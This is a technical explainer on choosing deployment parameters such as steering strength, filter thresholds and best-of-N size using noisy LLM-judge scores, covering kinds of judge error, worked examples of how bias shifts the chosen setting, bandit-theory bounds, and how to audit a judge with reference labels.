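# Tuning deployment parameters with noisy LLM judge scores

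## Deployment parameters, judge scores and the kinds of judge error

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Whoever deploys the model must choose a few other numbers, called deployment parameters. A setting is one particular value of a deployment parameter. A common way to choose a setting is to generate outputs at several of them and have a second language model, the judge, score the results. Judges cost less than human raters. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives an example in which a human verdict costs $5 and a judge's verdict costs a cent or less. Judges also make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on their kind. Some add noise to the comparison between settings, and others bias it.

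### Three deployment parameters

The first example is the strength of activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering pushes the output towards some behaviour by replacing the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and the multiplier α is the steering strength. The vector is usually a difference of means, computed by averaging the activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that do not. If α is too small, the behaviour does not appear, and if it is too large, the model's performance collapses, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Searching for a good α can take many runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10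 at each of 22 layers, a total of 110 steered runs for one behaviour on one model.

A second example is the threshold of a filter. Suppose a classifier scores each output from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to break a rule. The system blocks outputs that score above the threshold or escalates them to a human reviewer. A lower threshold stops more bad outputs, but also more harmless ones.

The third parameter is N, the number of candidates in best-of-N sampling. The model drafts N responses to the same prompt, a scorer rates each, and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. A larger N raises the expected score but requires more generation (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). The scorer may be an LLM judge, so the same judge can both pick the responses and evaluate the choice of N.

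### What a judge returns

A judge can give a yes or no ("does this answer contain a false claim?"), a score on a scale, or a preference between two outputs for the same prompt. The tuner averages over many prompts to get one number per setting: the share of yeses, the mean score, or the share of prompts on which one setting's output wins. Preferences are also subject to judge error. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a win rate measures how often the judge prefers an output, which may differ from how often people would prefer it.

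The tuner wants to know a different number, the target quantity. It might be the share of answers that an expert would accept, or the share of harmful outputs that a filter misses. Choosing this quantity is a substantive decision, and two studies of steering made it differently. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) has a judge rate each output from 0 to 100 for the presence of the intended concept and again for coherence, then takes the unweighted average, so a one-point gain in either score can offset a one-point loss in the other. Hundia and colleagues score behaviour and fluency. They discard any combination of layer and strength unless more than 28 of its 32 responses reach a minimum fluency score, then choose the remaining combination with the highest behaviour score. These two procedures could select different strengths even with a perfect judge.

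### Picking the best setting, and staying below a limit

Tuning comes down to two tasks, and they ask different things of a judge.

One is to pick the best setting, the t at which the target quantity is highest. Only comparisons between settings matter here. Even if all the judge's scores are wrong, the tuner loses nothing as long as the right setting still scores highest, and choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal settings lowers the target quantity only slightly.

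The other task is to keep a true error rate below a limit, for example to let through no more than 2% of harmful outputs. The level of the estimated error rate matters here, because a judge that understates every setting's error rate by three percentage points can rank the settings perfectly and still approve one that breaks the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets this up as a statistical test, which presumes that the true failure rate is at or above the limit unless there is enough evidence against it. The test caps the probability of certifying a model that should fail. This caution can hold back an acceptable model, and the method aims to keep the probability of that small.

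A single project can involve both tasks. In the steering study above, the fluency rule is a limit, and searching for the highest behaviour score is a way of choosing the best setting.

A judge can therefore be evaluated only for a particular decision. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point for best-of-N, where the judge has to distinguish between several responses to the same prompt. Scores that look reasonable on average can still be of little help there, for instance if the judge often gives those responses the same score.

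### A model of the judge's error

Write V(t) for the target quantity at setting t and J(t) for the judge's average score there. Then

J(t) = V(t) + b(t) + e

where b(t) is the judge's average error at that setting and e is random error, which averages to zero. The table gives the four kinds of error that the model distinguishes.

| Kind of error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | e averages to zero over repeated scoring or more prompts | The same answer gets a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next |
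| Constant bias | b(t) is the same at every setting | The judge adds 5 points to every setting's mean score |
| Setting-dependent bias | b(t) changes with t | The judge adds 1 point at steering strength 1 and 15 points at strength 10 |
| Bounded error | The total error b(t) + e never exceeds a stated size at any setting considered | No setting's judged pass rate lies more than 3 points from the experts' |

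Random error comes from the judge's sampling and from the limited number of prompts. A judge that samples its answers may score the same output differently each time. Saha and colleagues model each score as a true score plus noise with mean zero, and stress that the noise varies a great deal between items, with almost none for a question like "what is 2 + 2?" and a lot for a question about what makes a good leader. Averaging n independent calls divides the variance of this noise by n, but does not reduce the error from having few prompts. With 32 prompts, the size of the validation sets in the steering study, an estimate of a true share of one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from the draw of prompts alone, however many times the judge scores the same 32 outputs.

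Repeating calls does not remove b(t) either. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates a judge's systematic offset, which belongs to the judge model, from the randomness of a single call, which depends on sampling options such as temperature. On both benchmarks it covers, MT-Bench and MindEval, the offsets contributed roughly a hundred times as much variance as the remaining noise. MT-Bench's default temperature for judges is zero, which keeps the random part small, so the ratio would be smaller for a judge run at a higher temperature. Still, a tuner who averages ten calls at each setting is probably paying to reduce the smaller source of error.

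The offsets in that comparison are differences between judges. Tuning is harder when a single judge's error changes with the parameter being tuned, as can happen with steering. At high steering strengths the model often produces degenerate text, and Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge may mistake it for the target behaviour, for instance by scoring nonsense as hallucination. The bias then grows as the tuner tries higher values of α. Their fluency filter is meant to remove such cases, but the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also produces the fluency scores. Other known judge biases, such as favouring longer answers, also vary with the parameter whenever it changes the relevant feature, such as answer length.

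Bounded error differs from the other categories because it describes the size of the error but not its pattern. An error that never exceeds 3 points may be constant, drift with the setting, or vary erratically. The idea comes from numerical optimisation. The survey *Direct-search methods in the year 2025* (2024) covers functions whose measured value always lies within a fixed noise level of the true one. For such functions, the noise level typically limits how close a search can get to the optimum. With LLM judges, a useful bound is hard to obtain. A 0–100 scale guarantees that no error exceeds 100 points, but that bound is too loose to be useful, and a tighter one requires evidence about the judge at the settings in question.

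### Yes-or-no verdicts

When the judge answers yes or no, two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outputs with the property that the judge marks as having it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outputs without the property that it marks all the same. Their difference is Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A negative value means that the judge is systematically wrong, and one could improve it by reversing its answers. (Youden's J shares a letter with the judge's score J(t) but is a separate quantity.)

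Suppose a share p of the outputs truly has the property. The judge marks TPR × p of all outputs correctly and FPR × (1 − p) of them wrongly. Adding the two and collecting terms gives

judged rate = FPR + J × true rate

This is a straight line that starts at the false positive rate and rises with slope J, so a judge with J = 0.6 shows a true difference of 10 points between two settings as a difference of 6. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue from this slope that judges should be chosen by J, and that plain accuracy can mislead when the property is rare. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled outputs were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other outputs, while judge B caught 57% and correctly passed 92%. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A shrinks real differences less because it has the higher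 Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49).

An example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how the linear relation between true and judged accuracy can raise or lower a system's score. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.6. A system with a true accuracy of 50% gets a judged accuracy of 60%. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel and the judged accuracy is also 75%. At a true accuracy of 90%, the judged accuracy is only 84%.

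So the bias of a yes-or-no judge changes with the true rate even when its TPR and FPR stay fixed. In the notation of the error model,

b(t) = FPR − (1 − J) × V(t)

For this judge that means an error of +30 points when no answer is correct and −10 points when all are. Strictly constant bias is therefore rare with binary verdicts. As long as J is positive, though, this sort of drift only squeezes the scale, and the settings keep their order. The serious case is the one where TPR or FPR itself depends on the setting. Statisticians call that differential misclassification, and they call the case of fixed rates non-differential. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, which compares successive versions of AI agents under an unchanged judge, accordingly gives each version its own TPR, FPR and J. A tuner can do the same for each setting:

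judged rate at t = FPR(t) + J at t × V(t)

There is good reason to expect the rates to change. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer of unsupported claims on 288 responses to six kinds of prompt. The scorer's overall F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the kinds of prompt. Each rate rests on at most 38 responses, and a formal test did not reject the possibility that all six were equal, so the spread is only suggestive. Fiedler's evidence is stronger. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge (Mistral Large) had a Youden's J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09, close to guessing, on answers from Gemma 3. The confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. Neither study varied a deployment parameter, but changing the steering strength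 changes the text that the judge reads, just as changing the prompt or model does.

The same line also converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate. Feng and colleagues replace a true limit α (their symbol, unrelated to steering strength) with FPR + J × α. If the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of sound outputs, a true limit of 5% corresponds to a judged rate of 14%. A 5% limit on the judged rate would be impossible to meet, since the judge flags 10% of outputs even when none is a failure.

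A filter is also a classifier, so its true and false positive rates can be confused with the judge's. The tuner wants to control the filter's rates, which depend on its threshold. The judge is used to measure those rates, and its own rates describe how accurate it is.

### Reference labels

To estimate TPR and FPR, the tuner needs a calibration set of outputs that have both a judge score and a reference label. A reference label comes from a more trustworthy source than the judge, such as an expert or an executed test. Calibration sets are usually small because people use a judge to avoid collecting many reference labels. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues pair 100 human labels with 10,000 judge verdicts.

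Reference labels can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree, or that a set procedure resolves their disputes, and then treat the result as the truth. This simplifies the mathematics but does not address errors in the labels. Crayton uses two language models as reference raters and states that neither supplies ground truth. The two models agreed on 94 of 96 responses in one sample, but in a larger sample one estimated the difference between two prompts at 7.0 points and the other at 10.7.

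Li calls even test results and database checks "reference standards, not ground truth". In one of the findings, a judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents on a customer-service benchmark because it penalised a procedural habit that the official reward does not count. The judge was wrong by the benchmark's standard, but an operator who minds the habit might say the reward was wrong. A judge's error rate is therefore always measured against a particular reference, and it is only as good as the match between that reference and the target quantity.

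Tuning then follows a fairly fixed order. The tuner works out which kinds of error could change the decision, measures the judge's error at the settings being compared, and corrects the scores with reference labels. Searching over settings or fixing a threshold is worthwhile only after these steps. Harder optimisation against the judge tends to exploit its mistakes. The tuner also needs to check the chosen setting on fresh data before release and again afterwards.

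## How each kind of error moves the chosen setting

A worked example shows how differently the kinds of error behave. Suppose a tuner has to choose a steering strength t between 0 and 10, and the target quantity, on a scale of 0 to 100, follows the curve

V(t) = 70 − 1.5(t − 4)²

The true value, V(t), peaks at 70 when the strength, t, is 4. It falls to 68.5 at strength 5, 56.5 at strength 7, and 16 at strength 10. The slope of the curve falls by 3 for each unit of t, so its curvature, k, is 3. The tuner cannot observe V(t) and instead picks the strength with the highest average judge score, J(t).

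### Random error and constant bias

Random error makes the choice less reliable without pushing it in any particular direction. Say the judge has no bias, but each setting's mean score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard error of 3 points. Strength 5 then outscores strength 4 about 36% of the time. With 36 times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and that probability to about 2%. Large mistakes are rare even in the smaller sample, where strength 7 beats strength 4 less than once in a thousand tries. Random error therefore mostly confuses settings that are nearly equal, and confusing those costs little. (The top score also tends to be too high, because luck helped to put it on top. This is the winner's curse.)

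If the judge adds 15 points at every strength, its curve is 85 − 1.5(t − 4)², which still peaks at 4, so the tuner makes the right choice. But the error matters if there is also a release rule, such as a minimum score of 80. The true score is at most 70, so no strength should pass, yet every strength from about 2.2 to 5.8 passes on the judge's scores. Scoring more prompts would make those scores more precise but wouldn't remove the 15-point error. Reference labels can correct it, and because the error is the same at every strength, labels at any one setting are enough to estimate it.

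A yes-or-no judge with fixed error rates across settings does little harm when the task is to pick the best one, because it shrinks the differences between their expected scores without changing the order. Smaller differences take more prompts to detect. With a Youden's J of 0.6 and the same random error per prompt, telling two settings apart takes about 2.8 times as many prompts as with an error-free judge.

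### Bias that changes with the setting

Suppose instead that the judge's error rises by s points for each unit of steering strength:

b(t) = s(t − 5)

The error is zero at strength 5, negative below it and positive above it. The judge's curve peaks where its slope is zero, that is, where −3(t − 4) + s = 0. The tuner therefore picks t = 4 + s/3. For a peak with curvature k, the choice moves by

shift = s/k

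and since V falls by (k/2) × shift² at that distance from its peak, the move costs

loss = s²/(2k)

With s = 3, the tuner picks strength 5 and loses 1.5 points. With s = 9, it picks strength 7 and loses 13.5 points. Tripling the drift triples the shift in strength and multiplies the loss by nine. A small drift causes little loss because the curve is nearly flat close to its peak, but the loss grows quickly as the drift increases. With s = 18, the tuner picks strength 10, the end of the range, and loses 54 points.

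For a given drift, the loss is larger when the peak is broad and flat. If the curvature k were 1 instead of 3, a drift of 3 points per unit would move the choice by three units and lose 4.5 points. A shift of a given size loses fewer points on a flat peak, but the drift moves the choice so much further that the total loss is higher.

The formulas assume that the drift is linear. Some errors may appear suddenly, for example once steering is strong enough to produce degenerate text that the judge scores incorrectly. A judge might be accurate below strength 8 and add a fixed bonus from there on. The true value is 70 at strength 4 and 46 at strength 8. A bonus of 20 points raises the score at strength 8 to 66, so the tuner still picks strength 4 and loses nothing. A bonus of 30 raises it to 76, so the tuner picks strength 8 and loses 24 points. This error would not show up in the scores near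 strength 4.

The straight-line drift is hard to notice for another reason. With s = 3, the judge's curve works out as

J(t) = 68.5 − 1.5(t − 5)²

which has the same shape as the true curve, only one unit further right and 1.5 points lower. There is no kink or odd value to arouse suspicion. At strength 5 the judge is even exactly right, with a score of 68.5 for a true value of 68.5. An expert who audited only the winning setting would find no bias at all. The mistake comes from strength 4, which the judge underrates by 3 points.

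An unbiased judge would produce the same curve if the true best strength were 5, so the tuner can't tell from the scores which setting to choose. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. They study the choice between configurations of a service, such as chatbot variants, when the judge's bias may differ between configurations in any way. For every procedure that uses only judge scores, there are two cases with identical judge data but different best configurations, and the procedure is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, no matter how many scores it uses.

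*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about statistical models that estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts. The analyst cannot determine from the data how strongly a feature of the compared items sways the judge, so the "correction" comes from the analyst's modelling assumptions. Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, is an exception, because the analyst can show the judge the same pair in both orders and see whether the verdict changes. The analyst cannot run this test for steering strength, because changing the strength changes the text.

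More samples can make the wrong choice more likely. With the drift of 3 points per unit and the random error from before, strength 5 wrongly beats strength 4 about 64% of the time when the standard error is 3 points. A larger sample that reduces the standard error to 0.5 points raises this to about 98%, and a significance test would support the wrong choice.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of judges whose scores are averaged. Averaging across judges, like averaging repeated calls to one judge, reduces only the errors that are centred on the truth. If a judge fails in one direction, the average stays biased however large the panel is. *ROPOLL* replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, which can withstand failures in just under half the panel. This would not help the tuner if most of the judges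 mistook degenerate text for the target behaviour, and judges built on similar models may well share that weakness.

A drifting bias makes a release rule err in both directions, and no single adjustment of the gate fixes both kinds of error. If a setting must have a true value of at least 65, strengths from about 2.2 to 5.8 qualify. With s = 3, strengths from about 3.5 to 6.5 pass on the judge's scores. The tuner would therefore reject some good settings at the lower end and approve some bad ones at the upper end, the worst with a true value of about 60.

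### When the error has a known maximum

Ao and colleagues' theorem allows any bias whatsoever. Judge scores become informative again once the tuner can limit the size of the error. Suppose that J(t) is never more than B points away from V(t) at any setting considered. Write t̂ for the top-scoring setting and t* for the truly best one. Then

V(t̂) ≥ J(t̂) − B ≥ J(t*) − B ≥ V(t*) − 2B

The outer steps use the bound, and the middle one holds because t̂ has the highest score, so the top-scoring setting is within 2B of the best. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) states the same fact for bandit problems, in which a learner tries out options to find one with a high reward. The 2B guarantee cannot be improved without further information, because if the judge overrates a worse setting by B and underrates a better one by B, the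 worse one scores higher whenever the true gap is smaller than 2B.

The same reasoning rules out any setting that scores more than 2B below the leader. Its true value is below the leader's even if the judge underrated it by B and overrated the leader by B. A setting that scores within 2B of the leader has to stay, because its true value could be the highest, or tied for the highest, without any error exceeding B.

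In the example with s = 3, the error runs from −15 at strength 0 to +15 at strength 10, so B is 15 and the guarantee only limits the loss to 30 points. The actual loss is 1.5. The discarding rule is hardly better. The leader scores 68.5, so the rule can discard only settings that score below 38.5. Among the whole-number strengths, those are 0 and 10.

The guarantee is loose partly because B includes constant bias, which does not affect the choice. If the judge's error had been 3t, running from 0 to 30, the ranking would have been the same, but B would have doubled and the guarantee would have been 60 points, more than the 54 that separate the best setting from the worst. Removing the constant part first gives the smallest B, half the difference between the largest and smallest bias.

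Most of the slack comes from looking at the whole range when only two settings matter. Leaving random error aside, J(t̂) ≥ J(t*) implies

V(t*) − V(t̂) ≤ b(t̂) − b(t*)

The loss is at most the difference in bias between the chosen setting and the best one, t*. Here that difference is 3 points, a tenth of the general guarantee. The tuner does not know which setting is t*, so they cannot compute this bound from scores. The bound still implies that a limit on how fast the bias changes among the leading settings is more useful than a limit on how large the bias gets at the extremes.

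Expert labels for the leading setting also help rule out other settings. *Multi-fidelity* bandit methods combine expensive, accurate measurements with cheap ones whose bias is at most a known amount, B. The method in *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (2016) rules out an option when its cheap score plus B is still below the true value of the best option. The margin is B instead of 2B because only one side of the comparison is uncertain. If experts established that the true value of strength 5 is 68.5, the tuner could discard strengths 0, 1, 9 and 10, which all score below 53.5.

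For a release rule, the tuner must leave a margin of B. If the required value is 65 and B = 15, the judge score must be at least 80, which no setting reaches. If the rule limits an error rate to 2% and the judge may be off by 3 percentage points, no setting can pass, even one with a judged error rate of zero.

### Fitting a model to scores with bounded error

The 2B argument assumes that the tuner scores every setting. When there are many settings, the tuner usually scores a few and fits a model to predict the rest. Errors at the tested settings then spread into the predictions, and bandit theory includes many results on how far they spread.

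Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study searches based on a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar settings have similar values and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. In one version of their problem, which closely matches the judge's case, the learner wants to maximise a smooth function but observes its value with random noise and a fixed, unknown error between −ε and ε added. Their bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best setting over T trials, contains a term of order εT√γ, where γ measures how complex a function the model can represent. For the smooth functions that such models commonly assume, the regret due to random noise becomes negligible per trial as T grows, but the regret due to ε does not. They also show that, in general, no algorithm can avoid a regret proportional to εT.

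Bogunovic and Krause give two algorithms. The first takes ε as an input and widens its uncertainty bands accordingly, which makes it explore more. The second doesn't need ε. It works in phases of doubling length, measures where the model is least certain, and drops settings that look inferior at the end of each phase. It may drop the best setting by mistake, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that one close to it survives, and the guarantee matches the first algorithm's up to logarithmic factors. That guarantee still depends on ε, so someone who uses the second algorithm without knowing ε can't say how good the result is.

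If the tuner must find the best settings with a stated probability, it needs an upper bound on its model's error even to search efficiently. *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021) shows this for a linear model that is only approximately right. Without such a bound, an algorithm that must meet a fixed confidence level needs at least as many samples as one that ignores the model.

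Fitting a model can also magnify the error. Lattimore and colleagues show that with a linear model of d features, finding an option within a small multiple of ε of the best can require testing nearly every option. A learner that tests only a few well-chosen options can still guarantee a loss of order ε√d. Their framework covers the steering example because a parabola is a linear model with three features (1, t and t²). If the true curve is exactly a parabola and the judge's error at the tested strengths is at most B, their general result limits the prediction error to about 2.4B. The loss from the chosen strength would then be at most 4.9B, or about 73 points. The curve spans only 54 points, so this bound doesn't rule out even the worst strength.

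General bounds like this are often too pessimistic. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) traces the magnification to the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which a fitting procedure can enlarge a bounded error. For a parabola through the scores at strengths 0, 5 and 10, this constant is 1.25, so the guarantee improves from 73 points to 37.5. The fit still puts the peak at 5 and loses 1.5 points. Maran and Szepesvári prove that for some of the models behind Gaussian-process searches, the magnification grows only logarithmically, where earlier bounds had a square root. The most common versions of these models do not automatically meet the proof's conditions on a limited range of settings, although periodic versions do. Even with a smaller multiplier, the bound still depends on ε.

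A large error can also do no harm. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example with two options worth 20 and 18. The learner's model wrongly assumes that the first is always worth three times as much as the second, so its estimate for at least one option is off by 8.5 or more, far more than the true gap of 2. The learner still always picks the right option, because every fit of this model with a positive value ranks the first option higher. The paper describes the full set of problems that are robust in this way, which can be large.

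The example works because the model's error happens to favour the better option. If the two values are swapped, so that the first option is worth 18 and the second 20, the same learner always picks the wrong one. The error is nearly the same size in both cases (8.5 and 10.5). This result explains why tuning with a poor judge often goes well, but a tuner cannot rely on that without knowing which settings the judge's error favours.

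### Where a bound could come from

Most of this theory takes the bound on bias as given. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024), for instance, assumes that the maximum bias of each lower-fidelity source is known, but LLM judges don't come with such a figure.

The score range alone gives B = 100, and so a guarantee of 200 points. Errors on individual scores can come close to 100. Acharya and colleagues describe judges whose malformed output makes the scoring software record a zero for every attribute. On one benchmark, this happened to an average of 3.4% of scores across their 13 judges, but the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. At that rate, a true mean of 70 would come out as about 47 even if every other score were correct. The tuner can count these failures at each setting. If they become more frequent as the steering strength rises, they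 are a setting-dependent bias that is easy to find and remove.

An audit gives a more useful bound. Experts label some outputs at several settings, and the tuner compares their labels with the judge's scores. This comparison gives an estimate with a margin of error, so the bound holds only with a certain confidence and only at the audited settings. Extending it to the settings in between requires assuming that the bias does not jump there. The estimate also depends on which outputs the experts label. They often review cases where the judge's score seems uncertain, and Ao and colleagues prove that treating these cases as a random sample can make the estimate converge to a wrong value, no matter how many audits there are.

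*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a third candidate, a mathematical guarantee about a judge's bias that needs no human labels. The method takes a fixed batch of prompts and responses and repeatedly alters one response in a way that should not affect its quality, such as reformatting it. It measures the judge's sensitivity as the typical change in its scores. It then pulls the scores towards a central value, adds random noise, and certifies that a random alteration of the same kind will move the processed scores by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. On a benchmark of 500 questions with four judges, the method achieved this for τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and the processed scores kept a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings.

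That certificate does not supply B, because it compares the judge with itself under small alterations, whereas B concerns the distance between the judge and the truth. A judge that consistently mistook fluent nonsense for hallucination could pass. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy, and they say the guarantee covers only the batch and the kind of alteration tested, plus unknown biases with no larger effect. They say it would miss a larger, unmeasured bias. They also note that the sensitivity is estimated from a finite number of alterations and may be too low. The certificate does not cover tuning, because a new steering strength changes every response in the batch, usually in content as well as format.

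The processing does not improve the choice of setting either. The theorem holds for any amount of noise up to a calculated maximum, so the guarantee does not come from the noise. Shrinking the scores towards a common centre makes the judge less sensitive, but it reduces real differences by the same factor. If the tuner shrinks all scores to a tenth of their spread, a drift of 3 points per unit becomes 0.3 and the curvature also falls from 3 to 0.3, so the shift s/k is still 1 and the tuner still picks strength 5. The sensitivity test is more useful as a diagnostic. For example, if higher steering strengths make answers longer, altering only the length shows how much of the judge's drift could come from length.

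Of the three sources, only the audit compares the judge with the target quantity at the settings that matter. The table shows how each kind of error affects the two tasks when the tuner has no audit labels, and whether collecting more judge scores would help.

| Kind of error | Picking the best setting | Staying within a limit | Do more samples help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Confuses settings that are nearly equal, usually at little cost | Misjudges settings close to the limit | Yes. Four times as many prompts halve the standard error |
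| Constant bias | No harm | Passes or fails settings wrongly, by the same margin everywhere | No. Reference labels at one setting do |
| Setting-dependent bias | Moves the choice by s/k and costs s²/(2k) if the drift is a straight line; a jump can move it much further | Can pass bad settings and fail good ones at the same time | No. They make a wrong choice more certain. Reference labels at several settings help |
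| Bounded error | Costs at most 2B, and often much less | Safe only with a margin of B, which may leave no setting that passes | Only with the random part of the error |

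## Measuring judge error at the settings to be compared

The audit compares the judge's scores with reference labels on outputs from at least three settings (low, middle and high), all generated from the same prompts. It should come before tuning, because checking only the winning setting afterwards can miss the harmful error, as in the worked example.

### Scoring the same outputs several times

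The first step, which needs no labels, is to have the judge score a few dozen outputs from the different settings several times and measure how much the scores vary. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), which tests a method for raising or lowering a model's tendency to flatter users, includes a check of this kind. The judge scored 30 responses, ten each from levels −3, 0 and +3, five times at each of three judge temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between mean score and level stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures, so the judge could still tell the levels apart despite the noise, although levels that far apart are easy to distinguish.

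Neighbouring settings are harder to tell apart. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, about the same as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Single verdicts vary more than mean scores. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Consistency also depends strongly on temperature. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

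A consistent judge can still be wrong. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues evaluated at temperature 0, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992, where 1 means perfect repetition) but also the strongest tendency to prefer an answer because of its position. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score student essays at least three times each. One or two calls were enough for a reliability of 0.80, but on three of four sets of English essays, even the most accurate judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters. The tuner can therefore use repeated scoring to decide how many calls to average at each setting and to check whether the judge becomes more erratic at high settings, but not to measure b(t).

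The repeats are comparable only if the judge stays the same. In Sunkavalli's data, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A tuner who scored the low settings before such an update and the high settings after it would mistake the update's effect for the parameter's. Keeping the same judge version helps, as does scoring the settings in mixed order so that any unnoticed change affects them all alike.

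### Labelling a random sample at each setting

Next, the tuner randomly samples outputs from each of the three settings and obtains reference labels for them. The labellers should not see the setting or the judge's score. Collot and colleagues recommend including responses from several models in a labelled set, because a judge may treat models differently. For tuning, the equivalent is to include responses from several settings.

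Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict instead, say 100 that it flagged as bad and 100 that it passed, distorts the estimated error rates by different amounts at different settings. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 at every setting, so that J is always 0.6. At a low setting, 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The judge flags 80 of these and 180 good ones, and passes 20 bad ones and 720 good ones. A sample of 100 flagged outputs will contain about 31 bad ones, and a sample of 100 passed outputs about 3. Calculating the rates directly from these 200 outputs gives a TPR of about 0.92 (31 of the 34 bad outputs), an FPR of 0.42 and a J of 0.50. At a high setting where half the outputs are bad, the same procedure gives the correct rates and a J of 0.60, so the judge appears to improve with the setting even though its true error rates are the same.

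Weighting the labels corrects this. At the low setting the judge flagged 260 outputs and passed 740, so each label on a flagged output stands for 2.6 outputs and each label on a passed one for 7.4. With these weights, the estimated TPR and FPR are again 0.8 and 0.2. This works only if the labeled outputs were chosen at random within each group and both groups were sampled. If experts label only flagged outputs, they never find the bad outputs that the judge passed, and the estimated TPR is 100%.

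Numeric scores need the same care. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same distribution as the outputs the tuner will later correct. He warns that over-sampling one end of the judge's scores biases the slope of a line fitted to judge scores and labels. The bias is greatest where the true relation is curved, because the line then fits the end with more labels more closely.

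### Plotting the error

For numeric scores, the tuner subtracts the reference score from the judge's score for every labelled output and plots the difference against the setting. A slope means that the judge's bias changes with the setting instead of staying constant.

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and each setting has 100 labels. The mean error at each setting then has a standard error of 2 points, and the gap between two settings has a 95% margin of about 5.5 points. In the worked example, the bias rose by 3 points per unit of steering strength. The tuner would need about 340 labels at each setting to detect the 3-point gap between strengths 4 and 5. Between strengths 0 and 10, the gap is 30 points, so 100 labels at each are plenty, and the tuner could estimate the drift at 3 points per unit, give or take 0.55.

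Settings that are far apart give a much better estimate of a steady drift in judge error than settings close together. The middle setting tests whether the drift is steady, since the error there would then lie halfway between the errors at the two ends. If it doesn't, the bias may jump somewhere, and the next labels should go to the settings in between.

The tuner next checks suspected causes of the drift, such as answer length. If the judge adds 2 points per 100 words, and answers average 150 words at the low setting and 400 at the high one, length alone produces 5 points of drift. To test this, the tuner plots error against length separately for each setting. If the same line fits all three settings, length could account for the drift. If answers of equal length still get different errors at different settings, something else is involved.

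Plots of judge error against quality are less trustworthy, because the human reference scores contain errors too. An essay that a rater overrated by chance tends to land in the top group, where a judge that did not make the same mistake looks harsh. Sunkavalli found that judges scored the weakest fifth of Brazilian practice essays 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below, but he treats these figures as upper bounds because of this effect. On the English essays, which had two raters, he grouped essays by one rater's score and measured the judge's error against the other's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but the pattern disappeared on one set and reversed on the other. The same check is possible in tuning if a second rater scores part of the calibration set.

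Editing an output can test a cause that a plot suggests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by comparing a complete answer with an expanded version and with a truncated one. A judge that favors length itself picks the longer answer both times, whereas a judge that attends to quality picks it only when the other answer is truncated. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a plain version of each pair of answers, a more formal version, and a version in which the flawed answer is about twice as long but contains the same error.

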